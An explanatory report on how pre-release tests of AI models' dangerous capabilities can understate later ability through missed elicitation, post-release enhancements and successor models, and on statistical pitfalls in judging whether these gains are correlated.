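# Correlation among AI elicitation shortfall, post-release enhancement and capability growth

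## Three ways a test can understate what an AI model will do

AI developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or carrying out long projects without human help. These tests can understate future danger for three reasons. Testers may miss abilities the model already has (*elicitation shortfall*), people may find ways to get more out of the model after its release (*post-release enhancement*), and the developer goes on to train stronger models (*capability growth*). A cautious developer sets an allowance for each and treats the model as that much more capable than the test showed. The right total allowance depends partly on whether the three quantities are correlated, meaning that a model with a high value on one tends to have high values on the others.

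In an invented example, testers run a model called Alder on a set of software tasks before release and find that it has a time horizon of two hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The testers didn't notice that Alder often handed in answers without checking them. One added line telling it to check would have raised the horizon to four hours. Half a year after release, an outside programmer writes a new program for running Alder, in which several copies divide up a long task and keep shared notes. Nobody had such a program at the time of the test. With the program and the instruction to check, Alder reaches eight hours. The developer then trains Alder 2, which reaches 32 hours in the same program, sixteen times the figure from the original test.

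### What the two-hour figure measures

The time horizon comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. It runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes horizons at 80%, which are shorter.

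The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the model itself usually works for a fraction of that time. The tasks are self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour task is one that would take a competent newcomer to the project two hours. Success varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

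Alder is weak by current standards. GPT-5, which has a slightly longer horizon, came out in August 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes public models' abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, a fourfold increase like the one from Alder to Alder 2 takes about six months.

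A language model on its own only produces text. To test it on software tasks, METR combines it with a *scaffold*, a program that gives the model tools and lets it repeatedly act and see the result. Testers also set a *token budget*, a cap on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write during a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that such caps keep tests affordable and comparable.

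Choosing the scaffold and the budget is part of *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of the methods: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. Another is fine-tuning, a further round of training much smaller than the original. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, notes that an evaluator may only want to know how a model performs in typical use. A test of typical use can be sound and still leave a large shortfall.

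*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, calls a capability claim that leaves out the test set-up "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Tests can also overstate what a model will do, because the model may have seen the answers in training or exploited a loophole in the scoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear whether current evaluations understate or overstate the risk for chemical and biological weapons. The three quantities cover only the ways a test can come out too low.

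### Sorting the hard cases

Elicitation shortfall is the gap between what a test measured and what the same model could have done at that time with the best available elicitation. For Alder, it is the gap between two hours and four. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) include Alder's flaw, submitting an unchecked answer with budget left, as an example of a "spurious" failure, one that testers can fix easily and that has little to do with underlying ability. Other examples are a bug that cuts off the task instructions and a refusal that a little fine-tuning would remove. METR treats failures with no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea, as real if they remain after a good-faith attempt to fix them. Some of those will also turn out to have been fixable. METR described its sorting of failures as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not confirmed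 it by experiment.

Post-release enhancement is a gain in what a released model can do that comes from new scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning or larger token budgets, without a new base model (the product of the long initial training run). It differs from shortfall in that the technique became available only after the test. Suppose the note-sharing scaffold had already been in public use when the testers examined Alder, and they had not tried it. The step from four hours to eight would then also be shortfall. If someone invented the scaffold a week after the test, the same step would be enhancement. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the ability was "in" the model all along, a question that may have no answer. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI in cyberattacks, argues that people elicit capability from a model and that it is not intrinsic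 to the model.

METR (2024) draws nearly the same distinction in an example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities. If a developer's own team cannot get much more out of a model in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But it cautions that the team may have been unlucky and missed a simple trick, which would be shortfall, or that general progress with AI agents may later make it easy to achieve gains that now take a lot of work, which would be enhancement.

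The gain from a larger token budget can count as either elicitation shortfall or post-release enhancement. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' estimated 80% horizon on narrow cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The whole sevenfold difference is shortfall if an attacker could have paid for 50 million tokens on the day of the test, but enhancement if the price only became affordable a year later. So "best available" has to mean available to a particular actor, and AISI's protocol considers how much skill and computing power different malicious actors would have.

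Capability growth is the rise in capability from one assessed model to its successors, through further training. A new training run on an old base model is hard to classify. OpenAI's first release of GPT-4 and its June 2023 update, both of which METR used in its 2024 experiment on GPT-4 agents, shared a base model, so the update could be called either an enhanced GPT-4 or a successor to it. A workable convention is to count the gain as capability growth if the developer gives the retrained model a new safety assessment, and as post-release enhancement if the gain reaches users before any new assessment, whoever did the training. METR takes a similar view in its account of the experiment, where it includes a developer's own improvements "before the next round of evaluation" among the enhancements that a margin has to cover. A new base model always counts as growth. The convention is somewhat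 arbitrary, but a different one would only move gains between the two categories without changing the total.

### From a measurement to a margin

A *danger threshold* is the level of capability at which a developer or regulator judges that a model could do serious harm without further protection. METR's protocol sets it at an estimate of the lowest capability a dangerous agent could plausibly have. The evaluator then measures the model, raises the score to account for further scaling and elicitation, and compares the result with the threshold. This adjustment is the closest precedent for an *allowance*, the amount added to a measured capability to cover one source of understatement.

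The *safety margin* is the total distance between measured capability and the threshold. In its elicitation guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that their margin is enough for what the model might do with more "elicitation/scale/time". These three terms correspond loosely to shortfall, growth and enhancement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues recommended a "safety buffer" in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) because they regarded any measurement as a lower bound on what later enhancements could unlock. In its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the EU also asks developers for a margin.

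Suppose Alder's developer sets the danger threshold at 40 hours, a working week. The measured horizon of two hours is far below that, but the three gains together raise it to 32 hours, only eight hours short of the threshold.

### Why count in doublings

Adding up hours would be misleading. The missed instruction was worth two hours to Alder, but if it also doubled the horizon of a 20-hour model, it would be worth 20 hours there. Counting doublings gives the same answer in both cases. The number of doublings between two horizons is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

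log₂(32/2) = log₂(4/2) + log₂(8/4) + log₂(32/8) = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4

| Source of the gain | Horizon before | Horizon after | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation shortfall | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 | 1 |
| Post-release enhancement | 4 hours | 8 hours | 2 | 1 |
| Capability growth | 8 hours | 32 hours | 4 | 2 |
| All three | 2 hours | 32 hours | 16 | 4 |

The 40-hour threshold is about 4.3 doublings above the measured two hours. METR's protocol used a similar scale, grouping tasks into levels, each covering tasks about four times as long as those in the level below, partly so that developers could express a safety buffer in evenly spaced steps. Percentage scores do not allow this, because a model that already scores 95% can gain at most five points, however much it improves.

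The sum works only if each step starts where the previous one ended. Testers have to compare Alder 2 with Alder in the same scaffold, or they will count the scaffold's contribution twice. Published trends don't separate the steps as clearly. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model it tests, so its doubling time probably includes some progress in scaffolds as well as in training. Gains measured separately also may not multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspected that several enhancements aimed at the same task yield much less than the product of their individual effects, though they had too little data to check.

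Their own unit was the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to match an enhancement. It multiplies in the same way, and most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5. But unlike time horizons, it doesn't work for agent scaffolds, because a model without a scaffold cannot browse the web or run code, whatever its size.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the number of doublings between two models, though it does change the number between a model and a threshold fixed in hours. Some errors affect models unequally. When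 METR enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and that for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, which changed the distance between them by about half a doubling. Exponential growth also fits the rise in horizons across models much better than a straight line does. For shortfall and enhancement, there is less evidence that gains behave as multiples, and measuring them in doublings is mainly a convenience.

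### Two conjectures

Alder's three gains add up to four doublings whatever their causes. But a developer who has to choose a margin in advance does not know how large each gain will be, and so needs to know whether a high value for one makes high values for the others more likely.

One conjecture is that models with a large elicitation shortfall also gain a lot after release. It seems plausible partly because some gains are counted twice. If users discover in June a trick that the testers could have used in May, Alder seems to improve after release, but the gain is shortfall by definition. The conjecture has to concern gains from techniques that had not been invented at the time of testing. It could still be true, for instance if some models respond strongly to better tools and larger budgets in general, whether testers overlooked them or they only became available later. Davidson and colleagues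 observed that larger models often benefit more from enhancements than smaller ones.

The other conjecture is that fast-improving model families are the hardest to test fully. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. A token budget that was ample for last year's model may therefore be too small to show what this year's can do. Test sets also have too few tasks that are hard enough for the newest models, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task set it was then using. These findings make the conjecture plausible but don't test it, because they compare newer models with older ones, not fast-improving families with slow-improving ones.

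If the three quantities vary independently, few models will have high values of all three, and a total allowance somewhat smaller than the sum of three cautious ones may be enough. If the conjectures are right, high values will tend to occur in the same models, and the smaller allowance would not be enough for the models that improve the most.

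## What it means for the three quantities to move together

In statistics, two quantities are *dependent* if one helps to predict the other. Different measures of dependence can give different impressions of the same models, and researchers can mean different things when they say two quantities "are correlated". The sign of a correlation can also depend on which models they combine and the scale they use.

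### Measures of dependence

Suppose researchers know the elicitation shortfall and post-release enhancement of four imaginary models, including one called Alder. Both quantities are measured in doublings of the time horizon.

| Model | Shortfall | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Birch | 0 | 2 |
| Alder | 1 | 1 |
| Cedar | 2 | 3 |
| Elm | 3 | 6 |

The *covariance* is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. The mean shortfall is 1.5 doublings and the mean enhancement is 3. Elm is above average by 1.5 and 3, so it contributes 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. Birch is below average on both and contributes (−1.5) × (−1) = 1.5. Alder contributes 1. Cedar has average enhancement, so it contributes nothing. The covariance is therefore 7/4 = 1.75. A positive covariance means that the two quantities tend to lie on the same side of their means, but its size depends on the units. Counting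 in quadruplings instead of doublings would halve every value and divide the covariance by four.

*Correlation* removes the units. It divides the covariance by the two standard deviations, which measure how widely each quantity is spread around its mean:

r = 1.75 / (1.12 × 1.87) = 0.84

The correlation always lies between −1 and 1, and reaches those limits only when the points fall on a straight line. A correlation of zero does not prove that two quantities are independent. If the weakest and strongest models had large shortfalls and mid-range models had small ones, the correlation between capability and shortfall could be zero, even though knowing a model's capability would help a great deal in predicting its shortfall.

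*Rank correlation* uses only the order of the models. Kendall's tau, a common version, is based on whether the model with the larger shortfall in each pair also has the larger enhancement. This is true for five of the six pairs here, all except Birch and Alder, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Many AI papers instead use Spearman's version, which is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks and is 0.80 here. Stretching a scale without changing the order doesn't affect either version. If the researchers recorded multiples instead of doublings, so that Elm had a shortfall factor of 8 and an enhancement factor of 64, the ordinary correlation would rise from 0.84 to 0.94, but tau would stay at 0.67.

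All of these measures give weight to ordinary models, but a safety margin is mainly for the exceptional ones. *Tail dependence* measures how often extreme values occur together. For a high cut-off such as the top tenth, it is the chance that a model in the top tenth for shortfall is also in the top tenth for enhancement. (The formal definition takes the limit as the cut-off rises.) Among 100 models with independent values, about one of the ten with the largest shortfall would also be among the ten with the largest enhancement. Suppose instead that five of them are, and that the order is otherwise random. Tau would then average only about 0.08, which most readers would take for no relation, even though a model with an extreme shortfall would have a 50% chance of an extreme enhancement, five times the chance under independence. Tail dependence is hard to estimate from small samples, because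 the top tenth of 20 models is only two models.

### Four claims with one wording

The claim that shortfall and enhancement are correlated may be about differences between models, meaning that models with a large shortfall also gain a lot after release. A developer could then treat a large shortfall in a particular model as a warning that it may gain a lot after release. Testing this requires measuring both quantities on many models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models from three developers in three scaffolds on the same general-assistant questions, which involve tasks such as web research and reading files. The results can be used to compare how much different models gain from a better scaffold. But all three scaffolds existed at the time, so the gains count as shortfall and cannot show how much each model would gain from later inventions.

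"Moving together" may also describe what happens within one model as testers try harder. More effort reduces the elicitation shortfall by definition, but it may not reduce what outsiders can later gain from techniques that nobody has invented yet. If it does reduce both, a developer could justify a smaller allowance for post-release enhancement by testing more thoroughly.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, varied effort in this way for six models on five benchmarks. They kept the scaffold fixed and allowed each model 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual budgets. They recorded when each success came, so a single long run also showed what the model would have achieved with any smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests AI agents on cyberattack and defense, treats claims about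 budgets as most credible when they come from such paired comparisons, with the same model, benchmark and run.

In its results on defensive tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with the fewest tool calls, while DeepSeek's models made more calls and scored lower. More calls went with lower scores across these models, but that doesn't show that Opus would improve if testers allowed it fewer calls.

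Any two quantities that both rise over calendar time will correlate, whether or not one has anything to do with the other. AISI reports that extra budget used to make little difference on cybersecurity tasks, because models soon lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from errors. Since November 2025, recent models have been able to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. The shortfall from testing with a small fixed budget therefore grew during the same months that the newest models became more capable.

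A causal link is plausible here. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the longer a task takes a person, the more tokens even the most efficient successful agent used. This helps to explain why a fixed token budget becomes too small for newer models. But the variation around this trend was large, and better scaffolds or new training methods could also have raised both quantities. A correlation over time might lead a regulator to raise all allowances each year, but it would not help to tell which of two models released on the same day has the larger shortfall.

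Finally, the claim that the three quantities move together may be about errors in their estimates. If a developer estimates all three with the same set of tasks, and the set has too few hard ones, all three estimates may be too low even if the true quantities are unrelated.

### When pooling families reverses the relation

Researchers often have only a few models from each developer, so they pool models across developers, which can reverse the sign of a relation. Take two families of two models each, with capability and shortfall in arbitrary units.

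| Family | Capability | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| A, weaker model | 1 | 3 |
| A, stronger model | 2 | 4 |
| B, weaker model | 5 | 1 |
| B, stronger model | 6 | 2 |

In each family, the stronger model has the larger shortfall. Yet the correlation over all four models is about −0.76. The overall means are 3.5 for capability and 2.5 for shortfall, and the products of the deviations add up to −7:

r = −7 / √(17 × 5) = −0.76

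Here 17 and 5 are the sums of the squared deviations. Differences within the families contribute +1 to the −7, and differences between the families contribute −8, because family B is much more capable on average and has much less shortfall. Using ranks does not solve the problem, since Kendall's tau is also negative, at −0.33.

Both signs are correct, but they answer different questions. To guess whether a model from A or from B has the larger shortfall, someone should use the difference between the families, which may exist because B's developer is better at elicitation. But when B's developer decides how much shortfall to allow for in its next model, it should expect more than last time, and the pooled figure would badly mislead it.

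This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, also happens in real data on language models. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, trained models to recognise names in one African language and tested them in another. They wanted to know whether transfer works better when a model represents translations of the same sentence similarly. Similarity and transfer were positively correlated within each of three models, with rank correlations from 0.37 to 0.60, but the correlation was −0.18 when they pooled all 396 results. The model with the highest average similarity score was the worst at the task, and this difference between models outweighed the pattern within each one.

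Pooling can also create a relation or hide one without reversing it. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), another study of African languages, one statistic had a pooled correlation of +0.296 with the outcome, which fell to +0.061 once the analysis controlled for language. Another had almost no pooled correlation (−0.009) but a correlation of −0.127 within languages. Anyone choosing between the two by pooled correlation would have picked the less informative one.

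Averaging each model family into a single point avoids counting near-copies as separate evidence, but it leaves few points. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a study of debates among copies of the same model, reduced 14 models to seven family averages. The rank correlation between its two main measures was 0.893, with a p-value of 0.012, meaning that a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that strong about 1.2% of the time. The correlation remained at 0.829 or higher when any one family was left out.

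With five families, even a perfect rank correlation has a p-value of 0.017, because two of the 120 possible orderings are equally extreme. With four families, the lowest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.083, so no rank correlation can reach the usual 5% level, however many models each family contains.

How a sample is selected can also distort the relation. If 16 systems combine every level of model capability from 1 to 4 with every level of scaffold gain from 1 to 4, capability and gain are independent. But if a leaderboard lists only systems whose total is at least 6, a model of capability 2 needs a gain of 4 to be listed, while a model of capability 4 needs a gain of only 2. Among the six systems listed, the correlation is −0.5. A study that takes its data from record-setting systems could, for this reason alone, find that weaker models gain more from scaffolds.

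### How the choice of scale can reverse the sign

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, which cannot exceed 100. If better elicitation raises one model from 50% to 70% and another from 80% to 92%, the weaker model gains more percentage points, 20 against 12. But the stronger model's failure rate falls by a larger proportion, three fifths (from 20% to 8%) against two fifths (from 50% to 30%).

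A common alternative to percentages is *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this scale the weaker model gains ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.85, and the stronger model gains ln(0.92/0.08) − ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.06. The correlation between a model's starting score and its gain is therefore negative in percentage points but positive in log-odds.

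Kendall's tau doesn't help here. Stretching the gains after computing them would not change tau, but in this case the scores are stretched before subtraction, which changes which gain is larger. For the two models, tau is −1 on one scale and +1 on the other.

In Starace's data, which of two models gained more depends on the scale used. On the harder of two question sets, excluding attempts interrupted by a software bug, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 31.4% in the basic scaffold to 50.7% in its best one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 69.4% to 86.0%. Haiku gained more in percentage points (19.3 against 16.6), but Gemini gained more in log-odds (1.00 against 0.81). The sample is too small to establish either order. The 95% confidence intervals for the gains run from about 10 to 29 points for Haiku and from about 9 to 24 for Gemini.

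Limited room for improvement makes the comparison even harder. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and the worst scaffold shrank as the Claude models became more capable, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace offers two explanations and considers the data insufficient to choose between them. Elicitation may matter more for strong models when tasks are hard, or Opus may have had little room to improve on the easier questions, where it scored above 80% in every scaffold.

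Log-odds have their own problem near zero, where solving a few more tasks can change them a lot. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-analysed published comparisons between single AI agents and systems of several agents. Across nine models on a set of software tasks, the multi-agent systems solved 1.7 percentage points fewer tasks on average, yet the average difference in log-odds slightly favoured them, at +0.056. One small model, GPT-5 nano, rose from 5% with a single agent to 35% with several, a gain of 1.98 in log-odds that offset small losses in other models. Each score was based on only 20 tasks, so the change of sign depended on one model solving seven tasks instead of one. Bounded scores are also one reason Sajjadi Mohammadabadi finds it hard to establish a reported threshold of about 45%, above which a single agent no longer gains from added agents.

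Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, and counting them in doublings avoids some of these difficulties if the test includes long enough tasks, but it is still a choice of scale. In a note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) points out that a horizon would predict performance on new tasks if it were stable from task to task. It also suggests that money is a more natural unit than time for comparing what agents and people spend on a task. If longer tasks also need more expensive experts, doubling the hours more than doubles the cost, and the gains of strong models would look larger in money than in time.

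The best way to guard against a result that depends on the choice of scale is to compute the relation on more than one. The choice matters less if the sign stays the same. If the sign changes, the finding reflects the scale as much as the models, and someone setting an allowance should use the scale on which the danger threshold is defined.

### Level and rate

Capability growth is a rate, or at least a change between one model and the next, but most studies measure the level of capability, by comparing strong models with weak ones or new ones with old ones. Which measure is used can change the sign of a correlation. Suppose that within a year one model family's time horizon goes from 1 hour to 8, and another's goes from 16 hours to 32. The second family is far more capable throughout, but its horizon doubled only once, while the first family's doubled three times. If the second family also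 has the larger elicitation shortfall, then shortfall rises with the level of capability and falls with the rate of growth.

McFadyen and colleagues come closer than most to measuring both growth and shortfall. They tested three successive releases from each of two families, Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, with the same budgets and scaffold. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, but like AISI's results on extra tokens, this compares newer models with older ones. Two families provide only two growth rates, so any correlation between growth and shortfall would be exactly 1 or −1, because two points always lie on a line.

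AISI's trend for cybersecurity tasks measures a rate of growth. In February 2026, AISI estimated that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports AISI's later estimates of a doubling every 67 to 91 days with the 2.5-million-token cap and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens.

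The larger budget thus raised the rate of growth as well as the level, so a developer who measures growth with a small fixed budget may underestimate it. But these figures describe the best models as a group. Testing the conjecture about fast-improving families would require a growth rate and a shortfall for each family.

Rates are also noisier than levels. Suppose the errors in measured horizons are independent and have a standard deviation of half a doubling. The error in the difference between two releases then has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 doublings. If the releases are six months apart, the error in the yearly rate is about 1.4 doublings. This noise tends to pull a correlation towards zero, so a study with few releases could easily miss a real relation between growth and shortfall.

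### Questions to ask of a study

- Did the researchers compare different models, different amounts of effort on one model, or different dates?
- When they changed the budget or the scaffold, did they keep the model and the tasks the same?
- How many separately developed families did they include, and does the relation hold inside the families?
- Did a model's score affect whether it entered the sample?
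- How close were the scores to 0% or 100%, and does the sign survive a change from percentage points to log-odds?
- Did they measure how fast capability grew, or only how high it was?
- Did the techniques behind a gain already exist when the original test took place?

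## Hidden capability and gains after release

Models with a larger elicitation shortfall should also seem to improve more after release. Testers and users draw out a model's abilities by the same methods, and any ability that testers miss stays in the model. Many more people work with the model after release, and some of them will find part of what the testers missed.

Each step holds only in part. Even where the whole argument holds, it may describe a single gain that a developer has counted twice.

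### The same methods, with different aims

The overlap in methods is partly deliberate. In its elicitation guidelines, METR asks testers to estimate what a model could do with plausible amounts of later enhancement, including fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a similar target, the score a model could reach if testers put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor. Testers could also use many of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, such as web browsers, example answers in the prompt, and programs that pass information between copies of a model.

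But users can specialise in ways that testers often can't. METR calls some failures "tradeoffs" because they are easy to fix on one kind of task, but the fix may do harm on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less would cause mistakes on other tasks. Similarly, some websites need extra code before a browsing tool can read them. An evaluator who wants one set-up for a wide range of tasks may reasonably leave these problems unfixed, while a user who cares about one website will write the code.

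Outsiders also usually can't retrain a closed model freely, so they have fewer methods than the developer's own testers unless somebody steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

### An ability that looked lost

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes an ability that a simple test would have missed. In 30 scenarios where a person needed support, GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4.1 at holding back unwanted advice (5.91 against 8.27). When the researchers added an instruction to reflect and validate, and to give advice only if asked, GPT-5's score rose to 9.32, above GPT-4.1's default score. They concluded that GPT-5 still had the ability but its default behaviour suppressed it.

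Any user could have added the same sentence after release. But holding back advice is a habit, which one instruction can plausibly change. The result is therefore weaker evidence about abilities such as finding a flaw in unfamiliar software, where a model may fail because it cannot do the task at all.

Once a model is gone, nobody can use the abilities that testing missed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before, partly because some were no longer public. Developers can end a model's later gains by withdrawing it, unless they have published its weights.

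### A fixed pool of doublings

In an imaginary example, better elicitation with the techniques that exist at the time of testing could add two doublings to the time horizon of one model, Hazel, and four to that of another, Oak. Testers find half of each model's pool of possible gains before release, which leaves a shortfall of one doubling for Hazel and two for Oak. Users later find 60% of what is left, so Oak, which had the larger shortfall, gains 1.2 doublings after release, while Hazel gains 0.6.

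The developer could also have tested Oak more or less thoroughly:

| Case | Pool | Found before release | Shortfall | Found later by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Oak | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Oak, lighter testing | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Oak, heavier testing | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |

In every row, the later gain is 60% of the shortfall:

later gain = 0.6 × (pool − found before release)

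Nobody knows the shortfall on the day of release. The developer knows only how much its testers found, and finding more can go with either a larger or a smaller later gain. Testers found more in Oak than in Hazel, and Oak gained more later. But for Oak alone, finding three doublings instead of one cuts the later gain from 1.8 to 0.6.

Suppose that in a developer's past models, each extra doubling found before release came with *b* extra doublings in the pool. Each extra doubling found then changes the expected later gain by 0.6 × (*b* − 1). Between Hazel and Oak, *b* is 2, so the later gain rises by 0.6. For Oak alone, the pool is fixed, so *b* is 0 and the later gain falls by 0.6. If testers find an unexpected doubling a week before release, the developer needs to know why. Users have one fewer doubling to find if the testers worked harder than usual, but if the effort was normal, the model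 probably has a larger pool than its predecessors and the developer should expect more gains later.

The comparison between Hazel and Oak also assumes that users find the same share of each model's hidden capability. If Oak has few users and they find only 20%, Oak later gains 0.4 doublings, less than Hazel's 0.6, despite its larger shortfall.

A pool of hidden capability also has no definite size. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that a model's performance on a task can always be improved in some way, so testing has no clear stopping point. Oak's four doublings, like the "best available" elicitation, depend on who is doing the work.

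All the gains users find in this example are still shortfall, because the techniques already existed during testing. If Oak's developer has allowed two doublings for shortfall, that allowance covers the 1.2 doublings users find, and adding another 1.2 for enhancement would count the same gain twice.

### Techniques that no tester could have tried

Suppose somebody invents a new technique a year after release. If it adds one doubling to every model, Hazel and Oak gain the same amount, and their shortfalls do not help predict the gain. If it adds an amount proportional to each model's original pool, such as a quarter, Hazel gains half a doubling and Oak gains one. Shortfall and enhancement then rise together, but both allowances are still needed because the technique adds capability that the best tester could not have found.

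A new technique can also make up for something the testers forgot. Suppose Oak lost its two doublings because nobody told it to check its answers, while Hazel's testers did ask for checks and Hazel's shortfall had another cause. A new scaffold that makes every model check its answers then gives Oak two doublings over its original test and Hazel none. One line in Oak's prompt would have achieved the same gain on the day of the test, so by definition the scaffold has enhanced neither model, even though the results look like strong evidence that shortfall predicts enhancement.

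There is little data on which of these cases is typical. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared agent scaffolds on a public leaderboard and found that their effects differ from model to model, but had too few measurements over time to tell how scaffolds have improved or how much further they could improve. Eli and Joel tried to predict such gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, and warned that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork.

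Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, give one reason to expect a positive link between hidden capability and gains after release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' safety policies, argues that later enhancements can be scaled up much further with these models because users can often improve them by paying for more computation. A test with a small token budget would miss more of these models' capability, and they would also gain more when computation becomes cheaper. The mechanism is plausible, but the assessment offers it as a criticism of one policy and did not measure it.

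### How much was left in GPT-4

METR's 2024 experiment on GPT-4 agents was an early attempt to measure how much outsiders could improve a model after its developer had finished work on it. METR built six agents on the same base model. The first used GPT-4 before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, in a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python code. The next two used OpenAI's original release and its June 2023 update in the same scaffold.

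From then on, METR kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for browsing, editing files, reading images and structured reasoning. In the final agent, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

The agents attempted 195 tasks in 12 families, including small programming jobs, server repairs, science questions and rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and performance had levelled off by that limit. By contrast, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that recent models would probably still improve beyond 100 million tokens in simulated network attacks.

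OpenAI's training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR's own work raised it further, to 38%, but that gain was not statistically significant. The gap between the two gains is also large in log-odds, at 2.10 for OpenAI and 0.36 for METR. OpenAI's gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

This result fits the version of the fixed pool in which early work on a model leaves less to gain later. The experiment followed a single base model, so it can't show whether models with larger shortfalls gain more. It also gives a reason to doubt that outsiders automatically find the remaining gains, because METR tried two publicly available agent programs with the same model and both did noticeably worse than METR's own simple scaffold.

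The figures could be too high or too low. METR chose tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents, and kept some task families only if a related model had solved at least one of their tasks, which may have exaggerated the differences. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may make OpenAI's contribution look too large. The figures could be too low because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service and left many obvious techniques untried. METR suspected that more easy gains remained on dangerous tasks, which OpenAI had less reason to train for, and it expected substantial room for improvement overall. The experiment predates reasoning models, so it is weak evidence of how much improvement is left in current ones.

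In the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, an online essay, a critic of METR argued that commercial coding agents get much more out of models. A sceptic replied that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on a software benchmark with only a command-line tool, against 74% with more support. The critic also argued that evaluators either miss important capabilities and create false confidence, or find them in public and help others exploit them. If the second point is right, publishing elicitation methods raises the share of hidden capability that users find, including in models the evaluators never tested.

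### A ceiling that moved in mathematics

Models with published weights, which thousands of people have fine-tuned, provide much more data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 that they tested themselves. They asked what score developers can expect after post-training (everything that follows the long initial training run) for a given amount of computation in the initial run.

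For each level of computation, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models don't exceed. This ceiling is more reliable than the best single score. For example, one fine-tuned version of the small model Llama-3.2-1B scored 48% on difficult mathematics, while the next-best version scored 8%. They did not investigate why, but note that isolated jumps can come from training on the test questions. If this one did, it would be a mistake to count it as a post-release gain.

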